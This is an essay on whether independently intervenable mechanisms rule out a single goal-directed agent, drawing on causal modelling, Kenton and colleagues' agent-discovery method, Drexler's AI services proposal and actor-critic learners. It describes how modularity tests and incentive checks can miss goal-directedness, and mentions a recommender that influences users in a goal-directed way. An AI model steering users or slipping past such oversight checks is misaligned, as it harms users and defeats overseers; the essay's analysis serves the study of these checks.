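# Do independently intervenable mechanisms rule out a single goal-directed agent?

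## What the modularity test measures and what a single goal means

Many systems that seem to pursue a goal consist of parts. An animal has organs, a firm has divisions, and a large program may have dozens of components that separate teams wrote. Here, a composite system is one whose parts an investigator can describe, alter and replace one at a time. The modularity test, which comes from the theory of causation, might seem to settle whether such a system has a goal as a whole. It checks whether somebody can alter each part without altering how the others work. A system that passes looks like a collection of separate devices, with no goal that belongs to the whole.

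Suppose an engineer maintains a warehouse's restocking software, which has three programs. A forecaster predicts next week's sales, a buyer orders crates, and a shipper books vans. When the engineer replaces the forecaster, the buyer and the shipper follow the same rules as before. She gets the same result when she replaces the buyer, and then the shipper. She concludes that the software as a whole doesn't pursue a goal, such as keeping the shelves full at the lowest cost. Even if her measurements are flawless, this conclusion may not follow, because it also needs a premise about how systems with a goal respond when someone replaces their parts.

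### Mechanisms and interventions

The test rests on structural causal models, which Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, describe as the de facto standard for reasoning about causes in machine learning. A model of this kind lists the variables of a system, $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and gives an equation for each:

$$X_i = f_i(Pa_i, \varepsilon_i)$$

Here $Pa_i$ (the "parents" of $X_i$) are the variables that directly cause $X_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a noise term that covers every influence from outside the model. The function $f_i$ is the mechanism, the rule that determines a part's output from its inputs. In the warehouse, the number of vans is a variable, and the rule "one van for every 20 crates" is a mechanism.

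If the noise terms are independent, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor per mechanism. The warehouse's forecast $F$, crates ordered $Q$ and vans $V$ have the joint distribution $P(f)\,P(q \mid f)\,P(v \mid q)$.

An intervention is an outside change that sets a variable or replaces a mechanism, made to see what else changes. Setting a variable is really a special case of replacing its mechanism, since the new mechanism ignores its inputs and returns a constant. A system has interventional modularity if replacing one part's mechanism leaves every other part's mechanism as it was. In symbols, after somebody replaces $f_i$ with a new mechanism $\tilde f_i$,

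$$P_{do(f_i \to \tilde f_i)}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \tilde P(x_i \mid pa_i) \prod_{j \neq i} P(x_j \mid pa_j)$$

Only the factor for $X_i$ carries a tilde. The others are the same functions as before the change, though their input values may be quite different. Lange and Kording illustrate this condition with a garden hose. Turning it on wets the ground but doesn't change how rain wets the ground. They distinguish this condition from statistical independence, the assumption that learning one mechanism gives no information about another.

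In philosophy, Daniel Hausman and James Woodward are among the main defenders of the modularity condition. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), they argued that the causal Markov condition, a central principle of causal modelling, is implicit in the idea that people can use causes to manipulate their effects. The principle holds, roughly, that once the direct causes of a variable are known, only its effects provide further information about it. They restated the argument in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), after criticism from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who in *Modularity* (2001) denies that causal systems are modular in general.

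Why go to the trouble of intervening, when the engineer could simply watch the system run? An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* shows what watching would miss. With numbers put in for its letters, it starts from two equations:

$$Y = 2X + U \qquad Z = X + 3Y + V$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Z = 7X + W$, where $W = 3U + V$. A model with this equation in place of the original one for $Z$ fits every observation of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ equally well. The two models make different predictions only under intervention. If someone intervenes to raise $Y$ by one unit, the original model predicts that $Z$ will rise by three, while the substitute predicts that $Z$ will not change.

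The example also shows that failing the modularity test doesn't prove a system is a unified agent, since the investigator may have drawn the boundaries between its parts in the wrong places. Suppose that the original equations are the true ones and an experimenter changes the mechanism for $Y$, so that the 2 becomes a 5. The true rule for $Z$ doesn't change, but anyone working with the substitute would see its coefficient jump from 7 to 16 and report that one mechanism had disturbed another. The error would be in their description of the parts. This fits the account in *What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward, 2002), which counts two things as separate parts of a mechanism only if it is possible in principle to change the behaviour of one independently of the other.

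### Running the test

The modularity test turns the formula into an experiment:

1. Choose the parts, and list the inputs and the output of each.
2. Feed each part a range of inputs and record what comes out, so as to have its rule on file.
3. Alter one part.
4. Feed the other parts the same range of inputs again, and record their rules a second time.
5. Compare any differences with those in a control run, in which the investigator goes through the motions of a swap but changes nothing.
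6. Restore the altered part and repeat the procedure for every other part.

People are most likely to get the fourth step wrong, because outputs are easier to observe than rules. Suppose the forecaster predicts sales of 40 crates. The buyer orders twice the forecast, and the shipper books one van for every 20 crates. The engineer then installs a new buyer, which orders exactly the forecast. The last two rows of the table show two ways the shipper might then behave.

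| Situation | Buyer's rule | Crates | Shipper's rule | Vans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | twice the forecast | 80 | one van per 20 crates | 4 |
| After the swap, shipper's rule unchanged | the forecast | 40 | one van per 20 crates | 2 |
| After the swap, shipper's rule changed | the forecast | 40 | one van per 10 crates | 4 |

In the second row, the number of vans has halved, but the shipper's mechanism is intact. It would still book four vans for an order of 80 crates. In the third row, the mechanism has changed even though the number of vans is the same. An engineer who compared outputs would therefore wrongly fail the modular system and pass the non-modular one.

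Woodward discusses the same pattern in real cells, using bacteria that make enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is available. At other times, a repressor protein blocks the genes for those enzymes. If a mutant gene that yields no repressor replaces the normal one, the cell makes the enzymes at full level whether or not lactose is present. The output of the enzyme genes changes drastically, but the same rule still governs them, which is that they work unless a repressor blocks them.

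If the list of inputs is incomplete, an unchanged rule can look like a changed one. Suppose the shipper also reads the stock level, but the engineer left this off her list. After the buyer starts ordering less, stock falls and the shipper books more vans per crate, as its rule always required. The engineer will record a change in the shipper's mechanism, although only an input changed.

The control run matters because the act of swapping one part can itself affect the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the placebo effect. If being given a drug helps patients recover while the drug itself does nothing, giving it to people is a poor way to find out what it does. In the warehouse, installing a new buyer may involve restarting the server, which may wipe the shipper's settings. Removing the old buyer and reinstalling it would reveal this.

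Testing a system of $n$ parts requires $n(n-1)$ comparisons, which is six for the warehouse and 90 for a system of ten parts. If each comparison has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, an investigator should expect four or five apparent failures among the 90 even if no mechanism has changed. Timing also matters, because a program that relearns its rule once a month may pass the test on the day of the swap and fail it five weeks later.

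### What counts as a single goal

Goals are harder to define than mechanisms. Biologists routinely describe animals as trying to find food or wanting to escape the cold, without supposing that all of these animals think about food or cold. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, argues that this way of talking has a real basis only where an organism shows "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to the single overall goal of enhancing its fitness. He takes the idea from human agency, where he holds that a person's goals should support each other, or at least not plainly conflict, and that the person's actions should tend to further those goals.

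The condition is easiest to understand from cases where it fails. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome with "sperm killer" genes, which disrupt sperm production. These males produce no sperm with a Y chromosome, and far fewer viable sperm overall. The trait evolved because it benefits the X chromosome and the genes on it, though it doesn't benefit the fly. Most of the fly's other traits, such as its mating behaviour, tend to increase its number of offspring, whereas this one tends to reduce it. Okasha writes that a biologist who treats the fly as a fully unified agent will not understand what is going on. Parasites can have a similar effect. An ant infected with the liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This benefits the fluke, which needs a sheep to complete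 its life cycle.

In both animals, each trait has a good evolutionary explanation on its own. The disunity appears only when we compare the traits and ask whether they serve the same goal. The modularity test establishes whether one rule changes when another does, not what the rules achieve together.

Okasha's definition refers to evolution, so it cannot apply unchanged to software or a firm, but its structure carries over. A composite system has a single goal when its outputs jointly serve one objective and it trades its parts off against each other to achieve that objective. The second condition excludes systems whose parts merely don't conflict. Suppose the price of van hire doubles. A restocking system with the single goal of keeping shelves full at the lowest cost would order larger loads less often, accepting higher storage costs to save on vans. Three programs that merely don't interfere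 with each other would carry on as before.

Wilson, in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha's 2018 book on the same theme, points out that a strict reading of the unity condition would disqualify almost every organism, because conflict among genes is so common. Wilson accepts that Okasha does not intend the strict reading, and Okasha allows for minor deviations. But Wilson argues that if unity comes in degrees, it becomes less clear how to use the condition to decide what counts as an agent. This is a fair complaint about borderline cases, but in the warehouse case it mostly affects the wording. The engineer should claim that the software does not have a single goal to any substantial degree.

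### From separate parts to no goal

The engineer's conclusion is also less simple than it looks, because it is easy to run three claims together:

- The parts are distinct mechanisms.
- No part has a goal.
- The whole has no goal.

Her measurements bear directly only on whether the parts are distinct mechanisms. That leaves open whether any of them has a goal. In a sealed-bid auction, one bidder can adopt a new strategy and the rest will go on bidding by the same rules, since they never learn of it. Each bidder is nonetheless trying to win at a good price. (The bidders taken together are not trying to do anything.)

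Showing that the parts lack goals doesn't settle whether the whole has any. Okasha attributes functions to an organism's traits, but goals and preferences only to the whole organism. For example, a meerkat's warning behaviour has a function, but it is the meerkat that wants to warn its companions. Similarly, even if the engineer could show that the forecaster, the buyer and the shipper are just lookup tables, she would still have to ask what the three do together.

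To get from her measurements to her conclusion she needs a bridge. Set out in full, the inference runs as follows:

1. An investigator can replace the mechanism of any one part of the system, and the mechanisms of all the other parts stay as they were.
2. If the system had a single goal, replacing the mechanism of one part would nearly always change the mechanism of at least one other part.
3. Therefore, the system almost certainly has no single goal.

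The experiment can establish the first premise. The second is a general claim about systems with goals, so swapping parts in one warehouse can't support it. The second premise still has some appeal. When orders shrink and the shipper sends smaller loads in the same number of vans, it does what we would expect of a system that serves the goal of full shelves.

A pass rules out a single goal, rather than making one somewhat less likely, only if systems with a single goal nearly always fail the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that her software has a single goal, and that every system without one passes. If only 2 in 100 systems with a single goal would pass, a pass should lower her estimate to about 2%, and "rules out" is a reasonable description. If 60 in 100 would pass, her estimate should fall only to 37.5%. If systems without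 a single goal also pass just 60 times in 100, her estimate should stay at 50%.

A single unusual exception would therefore do little to weaken the second premise. The premise would fail if many ordinary systems had a single goal and still passed the test, for reasons that many other systems share.

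## Why independent mechanisms seem to exclude an agent

The engineer's second premise was that replacing one part of a system with a single goal would nearly always change the mechanism of another part. If this premise held, people who build AI could put it to practical use. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a route to very broad capability that doesn't depend on building an agent with broad goals. Developers would automate one task after another, producing a large collection of services that includes the development of new services. He calls this comprehensive AI services. Agents are one kind of product these services can supply, but progress doesn't require them. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop that January, Drexler (2019) reasoned that AI systems come from research and development, which itself consists of tasks that developers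 can automate.

Sotala (2020), in a glossary entry, defines a service as an AI system that performs a task within limits on its output, resources and time. A superhuman translator would qualify, even though it would need to know a great deal about engineering, history and science.

Drexler maintains that a system of services is not equivalent to one agent that maximises a utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is), even if every service in it is a rational agent. He also writes that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study. The modularity test would help here, because it would be hard to search a thousand services directly for a common goal that nobody intended, and much easier to replace them one at a time and confirm that the rest follow the same rules as before. But relying on the test requires showing that a measurable kind of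 separateness proves that the services don't add up to an agent, which is a stronger claim than that they need not.

### Mechanisms that neither influence nor inform each other

The best case for that stronger claim starts from a principle in common use in machine learning. According to the independent causal mechanisms principle, as Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, state it, the process that generates a system's variables consists of autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other. For the mechanisms $P(x_i \mid pa_i)$ this amounts to two conditions:

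- Influence: changing one mechanism does not change any of the others.
- Information: knowing some of the mechanisms tells us nothing about another.

The influence condition is the same as interventional modularity. The information condition is a further assumption, which Lange and Kording treat separately. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the principle with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries' stations are at different altitudes, so the overall pattern of altitudes and temperatures differs. But the physical law that relates temperature to altitude is about the same in both countries, and a list of the Austrian stations' altitudes would not help us work it out.

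They make the information condition precise by treating each mechanism as a string of bits. Two mechanisms are independent if compressing the strings together saves no space compared with compressing them separately. (No general procedure can find the shortest compression of a string, so this is more useful as a definition than as a test.)

Agents seem bound to violate both conditions, because an agent chooses its rule to suit its circumstances. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit will probably change its pricing rule if it learns that customers have become more sensitive to price, which violates the influence condition. And anyone who knew how sensitive the customers were could make a fair guess at the firm's pricing rule, which violates the information condition.

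### A causal definition of an agent

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, built a formal definition on this idea. They propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy, the rule by which it selects actions, if its actions had different effects. They contrast the firm with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as any designed plug, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

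This definition suggests an experiment, the changed-consequences test, in which we change what the system's actions bring about, let it learn of the change, and see whether its policy adapts. In the warehouse, the supplier might start packing twice as many items into each crate. If the restocking software aims to keep the shelves full and can learn, it should order about half as many crates after a few weeks of deliveries.

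Stating the definition formally requires a mechanised causal graph. An ordinary causal graph has one node for each variable. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each variable's mechanism and allows arrows between these mechanism nodes. The idea comes from game theory. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses such graphs to show how players' decision rules depend on each other and on the parameters of the game. In that paper, labels mark from the start which variables are decisions. Kenton and colleagues remove the labels and try to recover them from experiments.

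Their simplest example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so its position ($X$) matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and in the left-hand square the rest of the time. The mouse's utility ($U$) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it chooses right, its chance of success is

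$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30, so it should go right. Suppose the experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1 and runs enough trials for the mouse to notice. The two chances swap, and the mouse starts going left. Its decision rule has changed because the mechanism for $U$ changed, so the graph gets an arrow from the mechanism of $U$ to the mechanism of $D$. Making the ice slippery enough that $p = 0.25$ would have the same effect, so the graph also gets an arrow from the mechanism of $X$ to the mechanism of $D$. In general, the chance from going right minus the chance from going left is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, so the best choice flips when either factor changes sign. There are no arrows in the other direction, because training the mouse always to go left would not alter the ice or move the cheese.

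An arrow between mechanisms isn't yet proof of a decision, since one mechanism might respond to another for reasons that have nothing to do with goals. Kenton and colleagues therefore pick out what they call terminal edges. An arrow from the mechanism of $W$ to the mechanism of $V$ is terminal if it passes two checks:

1. The mechanism of $V$ still responds to the mechanism of $W$ after the experimenter stops $W$ from affecting anything further along.
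2. The mechanism of $V$ no longer responds once the experimenter stops $V$ from affecting anything further along.

The first check separates what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. The arrow from $U$ passes, because $U$ has no further effects to block. The arrow from $X$ fails, because the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice if its chance of finding cheese no longer depended on where it stood. The second check establishes that the response serves a purpose. If the mouse's choice had no effect on where it ended up, moving the cheese would give it no reason to choose differently. A terminal edge runs from a utility to a decision, and the method assigns all decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges to the same agent.

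### No dependence, no agent

Kenton and colleagues also apply the method to a system with no agents. A variable $X$ affects $Y$, which affects $Z$, and none of the three mechanisms responds to a change in another. Without edges between mechanisms there are no terminal edges, so the method identifies no decisions or utilities and returns an ordinary causal graph. The warehouse software also has no edges between its mechanisms, according to the engineer's measurements.

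If every mechanism stays the same under lasting changes to each of the others, the method will find no agent. To see why, suppose the variables include an agent's decision $D$ and its utility $U$, which $D$ affects. The experimenter arranges the links between them so that $U$ copies $D$, and the agent chooses $D = 1$. She then reverses the final link, so that $U$ is 1 when $D$ is 0, and the agent switches to $D = 0$. She changed no other mechanism, so the agent's decision rule must depend on the one she reversed. An agent therefore implies at least one dependence between mechanisms.

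This is more than the engineer asked for. It excludes a goal for the software as a whole, and it also excludes an agent inside any one of the programs. It also replaces her "nearly always" with "always", provided that certain assumptions hold. The paper's first theorem states that the method recovers the correct graph, with the right decisions, utilities and agents, under five of them:

1. Causal paths from an agent's decisions to its own utilities link all of them into one group, which contains at least one decision and one utility, and no two agents share a utility.
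2. Whatever mechanism-level interventions the experimenter makes, every agent adopts the best available policy for every situation it might face.
3. An agent with several equally good policies chooses among them by a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges pointing at them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes through any deterministic function.

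The argument that an agent implies a dependence between mechanisms needs three of the assumptions, each of which can fail in ordinary cases. It doesn't need the assumptions about ties and terminal edges, which help the method label variables correctly.

Two of the paper's own examples violate the assumption about groups. The method reports a single agent when a human and a robot share one utility, and it fails to identify an agent that can affect its own payoff only through another agent's reaction. The assumption about best policies is also hard to meet, because real learners are often slow or stuck in habits.

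The assumption about the range of interventions matters because a change in consequences has to be large enough to change which action is best. Suppose the experimenter can move $q$ only between 0.9 and 0.6. At 0.6 the mouse still does better by going right, by 0.55 to 0.45, so it keeps going right. She would find no dependence, even though the mouse was after the cheese throughout.

If all the assumptions hold, independent mechanisms do rule out an agent. But an engineer who swaps parts in a working system usually isn't running the experiment the theorem describes.

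### Parts that cannot adapt

The result concerns mechanism-level interventions, which are lasting changes to how part of the world works, so a system can adapt its decision rule to them. An object-level intervention changes a variable in one episode, after the decision rules have settled. For example, if somebody moves the cheese for a single trial without warning, the mouse will still go right, and an experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that its rule has nothing to do with cheese.

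When the modularity test replaces one part's rule, the other parts have no opportunity to adapt if the swap lasts for a single run or if they cannot learn. For those parts, the swap is then no different from a surprise in one episode, although replacing a rule sounds like a mechanism-level intervention. If the buyer and the shipper are fixed programs, they would have followed the same rules after the forecaster was replaced, whatever the software's purpose.

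Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't count a thermostat as an agent, because a thermostat doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. If somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. But if the designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count that larger system as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, in the same way. The trained policy is usually frozen, so it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so it does count as an agent.

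One objection is that if we include the designer, every corkscrew is part of an agent, and the goal looks like the designer's alone. That seems right for corkscrews and thermostats, but it is less convincing for trained policies, because no person chose their rules one by one, and a policy that learned to win at chess will go on playing to win after its training ends. Whether the frozen policy is an agent depends partly on how we define "agent". But freezing a system's parts is enough to make it pass the modularity test, and its behaviour remains just as directed at the goal it was trained for, at least in conditions like those of training.

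The information condition helps somewhat here. A frozen thermostat satisfies the influence condition, since altering the heater doesn't change the thermostat's rule. But anyone who reads the rule "switch on when the room is cold" can guess that the device it controls is meant to produce heat, because the design process has left a trace of one mechanism in the other. The ordinary modularity test doesn't detect such traces, and finding one wouldn't prove much, because mechanisms can share information for more mundane reasons. For example, two programmers may both count in dozens because they took the same training course.

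Freezing can also hide a dependence that matters for safety. One example is a recommender that selects content to maximise the number of clicks predicted by a separate model of the user. Earlier work had judged this kind of design safe because the system's score depends on predicted clicks, so it seems to have nothing to gain from changing what the real user thinks. Kenton and colleagues reply that its safety depends on where the user model came from. If the developers fitted the model to past data on users' clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the model, which would in turn change what the system recommends. In that case, they argue, the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way. Somebody who swapped parts in the deployed system between two fittings would not see that its recommendations depend on how people respond to them.

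### Tests that end too soon

Parts that can adapt may still do so slowly. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described systems as nearly decomposable when the links within their parts are much stronger than the links between parts. Each part then behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, though the effects of the weak links accumulate over time.

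Suppose that the buyer and the shipper each apply a safety margin, and that every day each program moves its margin 1% of the way towards the other's. The margins are settings in the programs' rules, so a change in a margin is a change in a mechanism. Both margins start at zero, and then somebody raises the buyer's margin by one unit. Writing $b_t$ and $s_t$ for the two margins after $t$ days,

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + 0.01(s_t - b_t) \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.01(b_t - s_t)$$

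The two margins always add up to 1, and the gap between them shrinks by 2% a day, so

$$s_t = \frac{1 - 0.98^t}{2}$$

The shipper's margin has risen by about 0.05 after 5 days and by 0.43 after 100 days, close to its limit of 0.5. If the engineer's measurements are accurate to about 0.1, she won't detect the rise for the first 11 days, so the software would pass a week-long test even though it would fail a three-month one.

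Those figures are for a single shock, after which the buyer's margin can drift back. In a real swap, the new buyer would probably keep its own setting. The shipper's margin would then follow $1 - 0.99^t$, which looks the same at first but ends up much higher.

| Days since the change | Shipper's margin, after a single shock to the buyer | Shipper's margin, if the buyer keeps its new setting |
|---|---|---|
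| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Neither kind of drift is a sign of a goal. Two programs that keep averaging their settings aren't trying to achieve anything. But a system slowly adapting its parts to a common goal could look just as independent in the first week. The theorem avoids this problem by definition, because Kenton and colleagues measure a mechanism only after any learning has converged. They add in a footnote that complete precision would take an infinite number of rounds.

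A tester with less time has to know roughly how fast the parts could adapt before deciding when to stop. Waiting longer also makes it harder to attribute a changed rule to the swap, because over three months suppliers change their prices and staff install updates. The control run therefore has to last as long as the test.

### Variables left off the list

The method's result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint, which determines how a thermometer turns out and hence whether its reading is correct. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and the correct reading is its utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out the reading, the blueprint is again the decision, with the thermometer as its utility. Kenton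 and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable.

Every version of that example contains an agent, but with a worse list the investigator could miss it. An agent adapts when the consequences of its actions change, so if the list includes none of the consequences it cares about, the investigator may never make the change that would reveal it. This is a particular danger for the modularity test, where investigators may naturally list only the parts of the system.

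Suppose the shipper does learn, and for each order it books the number of vans that minimises the combined cost of van hire and late-delivery penalties. The engineer replaces the buyer and waits as long as she likes. The new buyer places different orders, but the cheapest way to move 40 crates is the same whoever ordered them, so the shipper's rule does not change. She replaces the forecaster, with the same result. Then the price of van hire doubles, and within a few weeks the shipper is booking fewer vans for the same number of crates. It was minimising costs throughout, but she missed this because the other programs all act before the shipper, while the costs it responds to come afterwards and weren't on her list.

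The level of detail in a causal graph matters, as well as the number of variables. Kenton and colleagues describe an actor-critic learning system as two agents in a detailed graph and as one agent in a coarser graph, and they regard both graphs as accurate. A claim that a system contains no agent is therefore incomplete until somebody says which variables it covers.

### A toaster that fails

Passing the test doesn't exclude a goal as easily as it seemed to, and failing it may not be good evidence for one either. A modular system can appear to fail if the investigator draws the boundaries between its parts in the wrong places. A toaster, which has no goal, can fail even when the investigator has described it correctly.

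Cartwright describes a well-made toaster in which heat expands a sensor until it touches a metal plate. This completes a circuit, and an electromagnet pulls back a catch, which releases a lever. The lever moves forward, breaking the circuit and pushing the toast rack open. A bolt fixes the rack to the lever, so the rack must move exactly as the lever does. She asks what cause could affect the rack's movement and nothing else. If somebody clamps the rack, the lever stops too, and the circuit stays closed.

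The version of modularity that she rejects here requires each effect in a system to have its own cause, which can vary independently of the other effects' causes. This differs slightly from interventional modularity, but the toaster is a problem for both. While the bolt holds, nobody can change the rule for the rack's movement without also changing the rule for the lever's.

Hausman's defence of modularity suggests a reply. The complete cause of the rack's movement includes helping factors as well as the lever, and the bolt looks like a helping factor for the rack alone. If somebody removes it, the lever will still move but the rack will not. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what makes this the device it is, so without it we would be studying a different machine with different causal laws. She also finds it odd that a universal requirement of modularity seems to imply that nobody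 could build a bomb that cannot be defused.

The toaster fails the modularity test if the bolt is a fixed feature of the design, but may well pass if the bolt is another part that an investigator can adjust. It has no goal in either case, as the changed-consequences test confirms. If the owner sets the toaster on its side, so that every slice lands on the floor, the lever will still release the rack in the same way after a hundred slices. Even if someone drew an arrow from the mechanism of the lever to the mechanism of the rack, it would not be a terminal edge, because the rack follows the lever just as closely when there is no bread in it.

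## An actor and a critic trained together

In one common reinforcement learning design, developers train two programs together, each with a different objective. The critic predicts how much reward each available action would earn, and the actor learns to take the actions that the critic rates highly. The pair seems to pursue reward, although neither program has earning reward as its objective.

Suppose the warehouse replaces its shipper with a learner of this kind, which hires one of two van firms, Ash or Birch, for each order. This choice is the action $A$. It affects whether the delivery arrives on time, which is the state $S$. The reward $R$ is 1 if the delivery is on time and 0 if it is late. Ash is on time with probability 0.8 and Birch with probability 0.3.

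The critic's output $Q$ is a pair of scores, one for each firm. Kenton and colleagues give the actor the utility $Y$ and the critic the utility $W$:

$$Y = Q(A) \qquad W = -(R - Y)^2$$

The actor does best by choosing the firm with the higher score, and the critic does best by giving scores that match the rewards. If a firm is on time with probability $p$ and the critic scores it $y$, the critic's expected utility is

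$$-p(1-y)^2 - (1-p)y^2 = -(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

This is highest when $y = p$, so a well-trained critic scores Ash at 0.8 and Birch at 0.3, and the actor hires Ash.

The actor's objective doesn't include deliveries. If a faulty critic gave 0.8 to a firm whose vans never turned up, the actor would meet its objective just as well. The critic's objective doesn't reward punctuality either. A firm that was always late would suit it as well as one that was always on time, because the critic could predict every delivery in both cases.

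### When the firms change places

Suppose Ash's best drivers move to Birch, so the two probabilities swap. What happens next depends on which programs are still learning.

| Programs that learn after the swap | Score for Ash | Score for Birch | Actor's choice | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.3 | 0.8 | Birch | 0.8 |
| Actor only | 0.8 | 0.3 | Ash | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.8 | 0.3 | Ash | 0.3 |

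If both programs learn, the system fails the modularity test, because changing the firms has changed the rules of both the critic and the actor. It would fail even if the firms were left off the list of parts, because if the engineer replaced the critic with one that preferred Birch, the actor would learn to hire Birch.

If she holds the critic fixed, swapping the probabilities changes neither program's rule. The pair still fails the full test, which alters every part in turn, because the actor adapts when she replaces the critic. The pair passes only if both programs are frozen, and any frozen system would pass.

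The result in the top row of the table also depends on the critic's score for Birch rising after Birch improves. The formula for $W$ scores the critic only on the firm that the actor hired. Suppose a run of bad luck had left Birch with a score of 0.2. After the swap, Ash's score would fall to about 0.3, which is still higher than Birch's, so the actor would keep hiring Ash. Developers usually prevent this by making the learner occasionally try every option. If it hires the lower-rated firm for 5% of orders, its expected reward in normal times falls from 0.8 to 0.775, but after a swap it eventually returns to 0.775 instead of staying near 0.3. The system then gives up some of the actor's score to keep the critic accurate, because this earns more reward over time. A single goal requires this kind of trade-off between parts, although here the developers chose the rate.

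### A learner that passes

So far, the actor's rule has been "hire Ash" or "hire Birch", which it learned in training. Suppose instead that it looks up both scores before each order and hires the firm with the higher one. Suppose also that the critic scores each firm by its average reward over its last 100 deliveries. The engineer lists the scores as inputs to the actor and the past rewards as inputs to the critic. Now neither program's rule changes when the probabilities swap or when she replaces the other program. The system still switches from Ash to Birch once Birch becomes more punctual, provided it occasionally tries both firms.

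This system passes the modularity test while it is still learning, and it pursues punctual deliveries as effectively as the version that fails. That is a problem for the engineer's second premise, because many ordinary learning systems can be described in this way, with a fixed learning rule and a changing record of experience.

An agent implies a dependence between mechanisms, and Kenton and colleagues use a bandit algorithm to show where that dependence comes from. A bandit algorithm is a learner that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a payoff. In a graph of two rounds, the mechanism for payoffs affects the first payoff, which affects the policy in the second round. When they remove the first round's choice and payoff and merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, a direct arrow from the payoff mechanism to the policy remains. Simplifying a graph by leaving out or merging variables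 is called coarse-graining. In the warehouse, the dependence between the firms and the actor appears when the modeller leaves out the record of past deliveries, and disappears when she puts it back.

### Two agents in one graph, one in another

Coarse-graining can also change the number of agents. The detailed graph of the original actor-critic system includes $A$, $Q$, $S$, $R$, $Y$ and $W$. Kenton and colleagues find out which mechanisms affect the actor directly by varying one while holding the others fixed. In one such experiment, shown in the middle row of the table, the firms changed but the critic didn't, and the actor kept hiring Ash, so there is no arrow from the mechanism of $S$ to the actor's rule. There is an arrow from the mechanism of $S$ to the critic's rule, and the firms influence the actor only through the critic.

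The arrows that mark a utility run from $Y$ to the actor and from $W$ to the critic. Because no such arrow links the actor and the critic, the method identifies them as two agents, and neither has reward as its utility.

The coarse graph contains only $A$, $S$ and $R$. Anyone using it would see the choice move from Ash to Birch when the probabilities swap, but not the critic that caused the move. The method now finds one agent, with $A$ as its decision and $R$ as its utility. Because the decision affects the reward through the state, this agent has an incentive to control both the state and the reward. No single program in the detailed graph has that incentive.

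The difference matters to people who use such graphs to check whether an AI system has a reason to influence something it shouldn't. Kenton and colleagues report that in 2019 the alignment researcher Christiano questioned the reliability of these checks, because a reasonable-looking graph of an actor-critic system led to the wrong answer. In that graph, the critic is the only agent and the actor's choice is a chance event. The critic's decision affects its utility only through $Y$, on a path that includes neither the state nor the reward. Someone applying the standard check would therefore conclude that the system isn't trying to influence either of them, when in practice it is.

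The error was to treat the actor's rule as a given, and an experiment would have exposed it. If somebody redefined $Y$ as minus the critic's score, the actor would learn to hire the lower-rated firm, so its choice is a decision. But correcting the graph isn't enough to reveal the incentive, because the check was designed for graphs with one agent. Kenton and colleagues write that a version for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and the critic.

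Someone who examined the two programs separately would correctly find that one seeks high scores and the other seeks accurate predictions, but the system as a whole still seeks reward. Parts with different objectives can make up a whole with a single goal because training adjusts one part to the other.

### Is the coarse graph only a convenience?

The frame-dependence of agency gives no reason to prefer two agents to one. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system has agency always depends on a frame, which includes the boundary an observer draws around it and the causal variables she chooses. They call these choices arbitrary and leave open how to make them well. Someone could cite this argument to claim that there are really two agents here and that the coarse graph is just a convenient shorthand. But the argument applies to the detailed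 graph too, because the actor may itself be a network of thousands of adjustable numbers, and calling it one agent is also a choice about the level of detail.

The coarse graph is better judged by whether it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Kenton and colleagues called it accurate but did not prove it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove it in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a coarse model as valid if interventions on the detailed model can be translated into interventions on the coarse one so that both models give the same probabilities for the variables they share.

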